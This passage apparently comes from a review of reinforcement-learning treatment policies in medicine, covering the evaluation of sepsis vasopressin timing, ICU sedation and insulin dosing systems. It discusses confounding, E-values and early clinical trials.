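| DQN, trained on the patient | 7.81 | 83.7% |
| DQN, trained on similar patients | 7.74 | 89.1% |
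| DQN, trained on all patients | 9.34 | 78.8% |
| Guarded CQL, trained on the patient | 5.82 | 99.9% |
| Guarded CQL, trained on similar patients | 7.00 | 89.7% |
| Guarded CQL, trained on all patients | 7.06 | 89.6% |

All six learned policies did worse on average, on both measures, than the behaviour policy that produced their data. A test against that baseline should have returned No Solution Found for all of them. The behaviour policy was unusually hard to beat because it had learned by trial and error on each patient's own simulator, which no hospital could do. Each simulator is also built from one patient's record, so its responses to treatments that the patient never received are guesses.

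### Hospital records

Kalimouttou and colleagues carried out one of the largest recent studies of real treatment records. In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low despite fluids. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and may then add a second, vasopressin, but no trial has established the best time to start it. The researchers learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from 3,608 patients in five California hospitals. They evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

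In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. The rule's estimated return, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was higher than that of the doctors' decisions. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower when doctors' hourly decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91).

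Agreement with a rule can be associated with survival even if the rule is harmful. In the example above, patients whose doctors followed the rule "never give the drug" had an unadjusted odds ratio for death of 0.45, because they were less ill. The colitis study reports the same weakness, since treatment that agrees with its policy may simply be a sign of better care overall. Adjustment corrects only for differences that are in the record.

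Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore calculated an E-value, the smallest strength of a hidden cause that could explain the whole association. Taking the square root of 0.81 as an approximate risk ratio and inverting it gives R = 1.11, and the E-value is

R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.46

A hidden factor could explain the result if it made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely and death 1.46 times less likely. The same formula gives about 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. A factor that raised both agreement and mortality, as the paper describes, would make agreement look harmful. These thresholds are modest, and the study lacked data on the source of infection and on when doctors brought it under control, either of which could plausibly have effects of that size.

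The researchers also looked for associations that should not exist. They found no association between agreement with the rule and dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, but this is little reassurance because hidden severity would not make death more likely in odd hours either. It is somewhat more reassuring that agreement with an arbitrary rule, to start vasopressin two hours after shock began, was not associated with lower mortality.

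The main result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. They call for randomised trials before any bedside use.

Insulin studies have also tested policies on outside records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a policy learned from 5,228 patients. Its estimated return exceeded the clinicians' by 1.29 in an internal test on 920 patients, but by only 0.39 in 649 patients from outside records. The smaller gain was still statistically significant, but a hospital that relied on the internal test would have expected more than three times as much.

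Experts in the same study reviewed the doses and rated the policy as comparable to or better than senior clinicians. Expert review can catch doses that are plainly wrong, but it can't show that an unusual dose is better for patients.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) doesn't estimate its policies' returns, because the researchers had no model they could trust to predict the effects of other doses. Instead, they measured how close the clinicians' doses were to each policy's, and whether closeness was associated with lower mortality and less pain. This avoids unstable weights, but hidden causes can distort the result, as they can in the vasopressin study.

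### Trials with patients

The strongest evidence comes from using a policy to treat patients, which had barely begun for the AI Clinician. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the first study as a passive evaluation, in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's advice so that it could not affect care. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the planned next step, in which doctors would see the advice at the bedside in four London intensive care units.

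The record listed the study as not yet recruiting, with a target of 64 participants. The study's main aim is to test whether the system works reliably in practice. Doctors would also say whether the advice changed their prescription and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. A randomised trial of patients' outcomes would come later.

Insulin research is further along. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system on records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It learned partly by imitating doctors' doses and partly by maximising return in a model of how patients' glucose responds. In a trial, the system recommended treatment for 16 patients for five days, and physicians adopted 90.2 per cent of its recommendations.

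Between the first and last days, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). The share of time spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while the share below 70 hardly changed, at 1.2 and 1.3 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and people admitted to hospital because of poor glucose control would probably have improved under ordinary care too. No patient had a severe low, but with only 16 patients, the true rate could be as high as 17 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

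*Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a system for people with type 1 diabetes, who need more insulin for fatty meals and less before exercise. According to a trial record on Syfrah, participants calculated their doses with a phone app for about four months and received the algorithm's adjustments weekly. This trial had no comparison group either. Weekly updates would also make a formal guarantee harder to provide, because each one adds to the total risk.

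The only randomised trial among these studies may not involve reinforcement learning. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, describe their system only as based on artificial intelligence. Several of them also worked on the 16-patient trial, but they cite a different study as the source of their algorithm. They assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to the system's advice or to senior physicians for five days. Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. Time in range was 76.4 per cent with the system and 73.6 per cent with the physicians, and neither group had a severe low.

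The trial's main analysis closely resembles a safety test. The researchers decided beforehand that time in range could be at most 6 percentage points lower with the system, and accepted a 2.5 per cent risk of wrongly concluding that it met this limit. Time in range was an estimated 2.7 points higher with the system, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the system passed. Fewer than 150 patients were enough because the test used the outcomes of patients who received the advice, without importance weights. But those patients bore the risk of a bad policy, which a test on logged data avoids because it is done before anyone is exposed.

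They set no such limit for low glucose. The estimated difference in time spent between 54 and 70 mg/dL was 0.2 percentage points, but the interval extended to 1.8 points, or about 26 more minutes a day.

A search through late 2026 found no trial in which a policy learned by reinforcement learning had to pass a high-confidence test on logged data before it guided patients' care. In the 16-patient trial, safety depended on the system's imitation of doctors and on physicians' review of its advice. Review is a safeguard, but if physicians accept nine recommendations in ten, that rate doesn't show whether they are approving good advice or failing to notice bad advice. In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who received poor advice often chose a treatment close to it.
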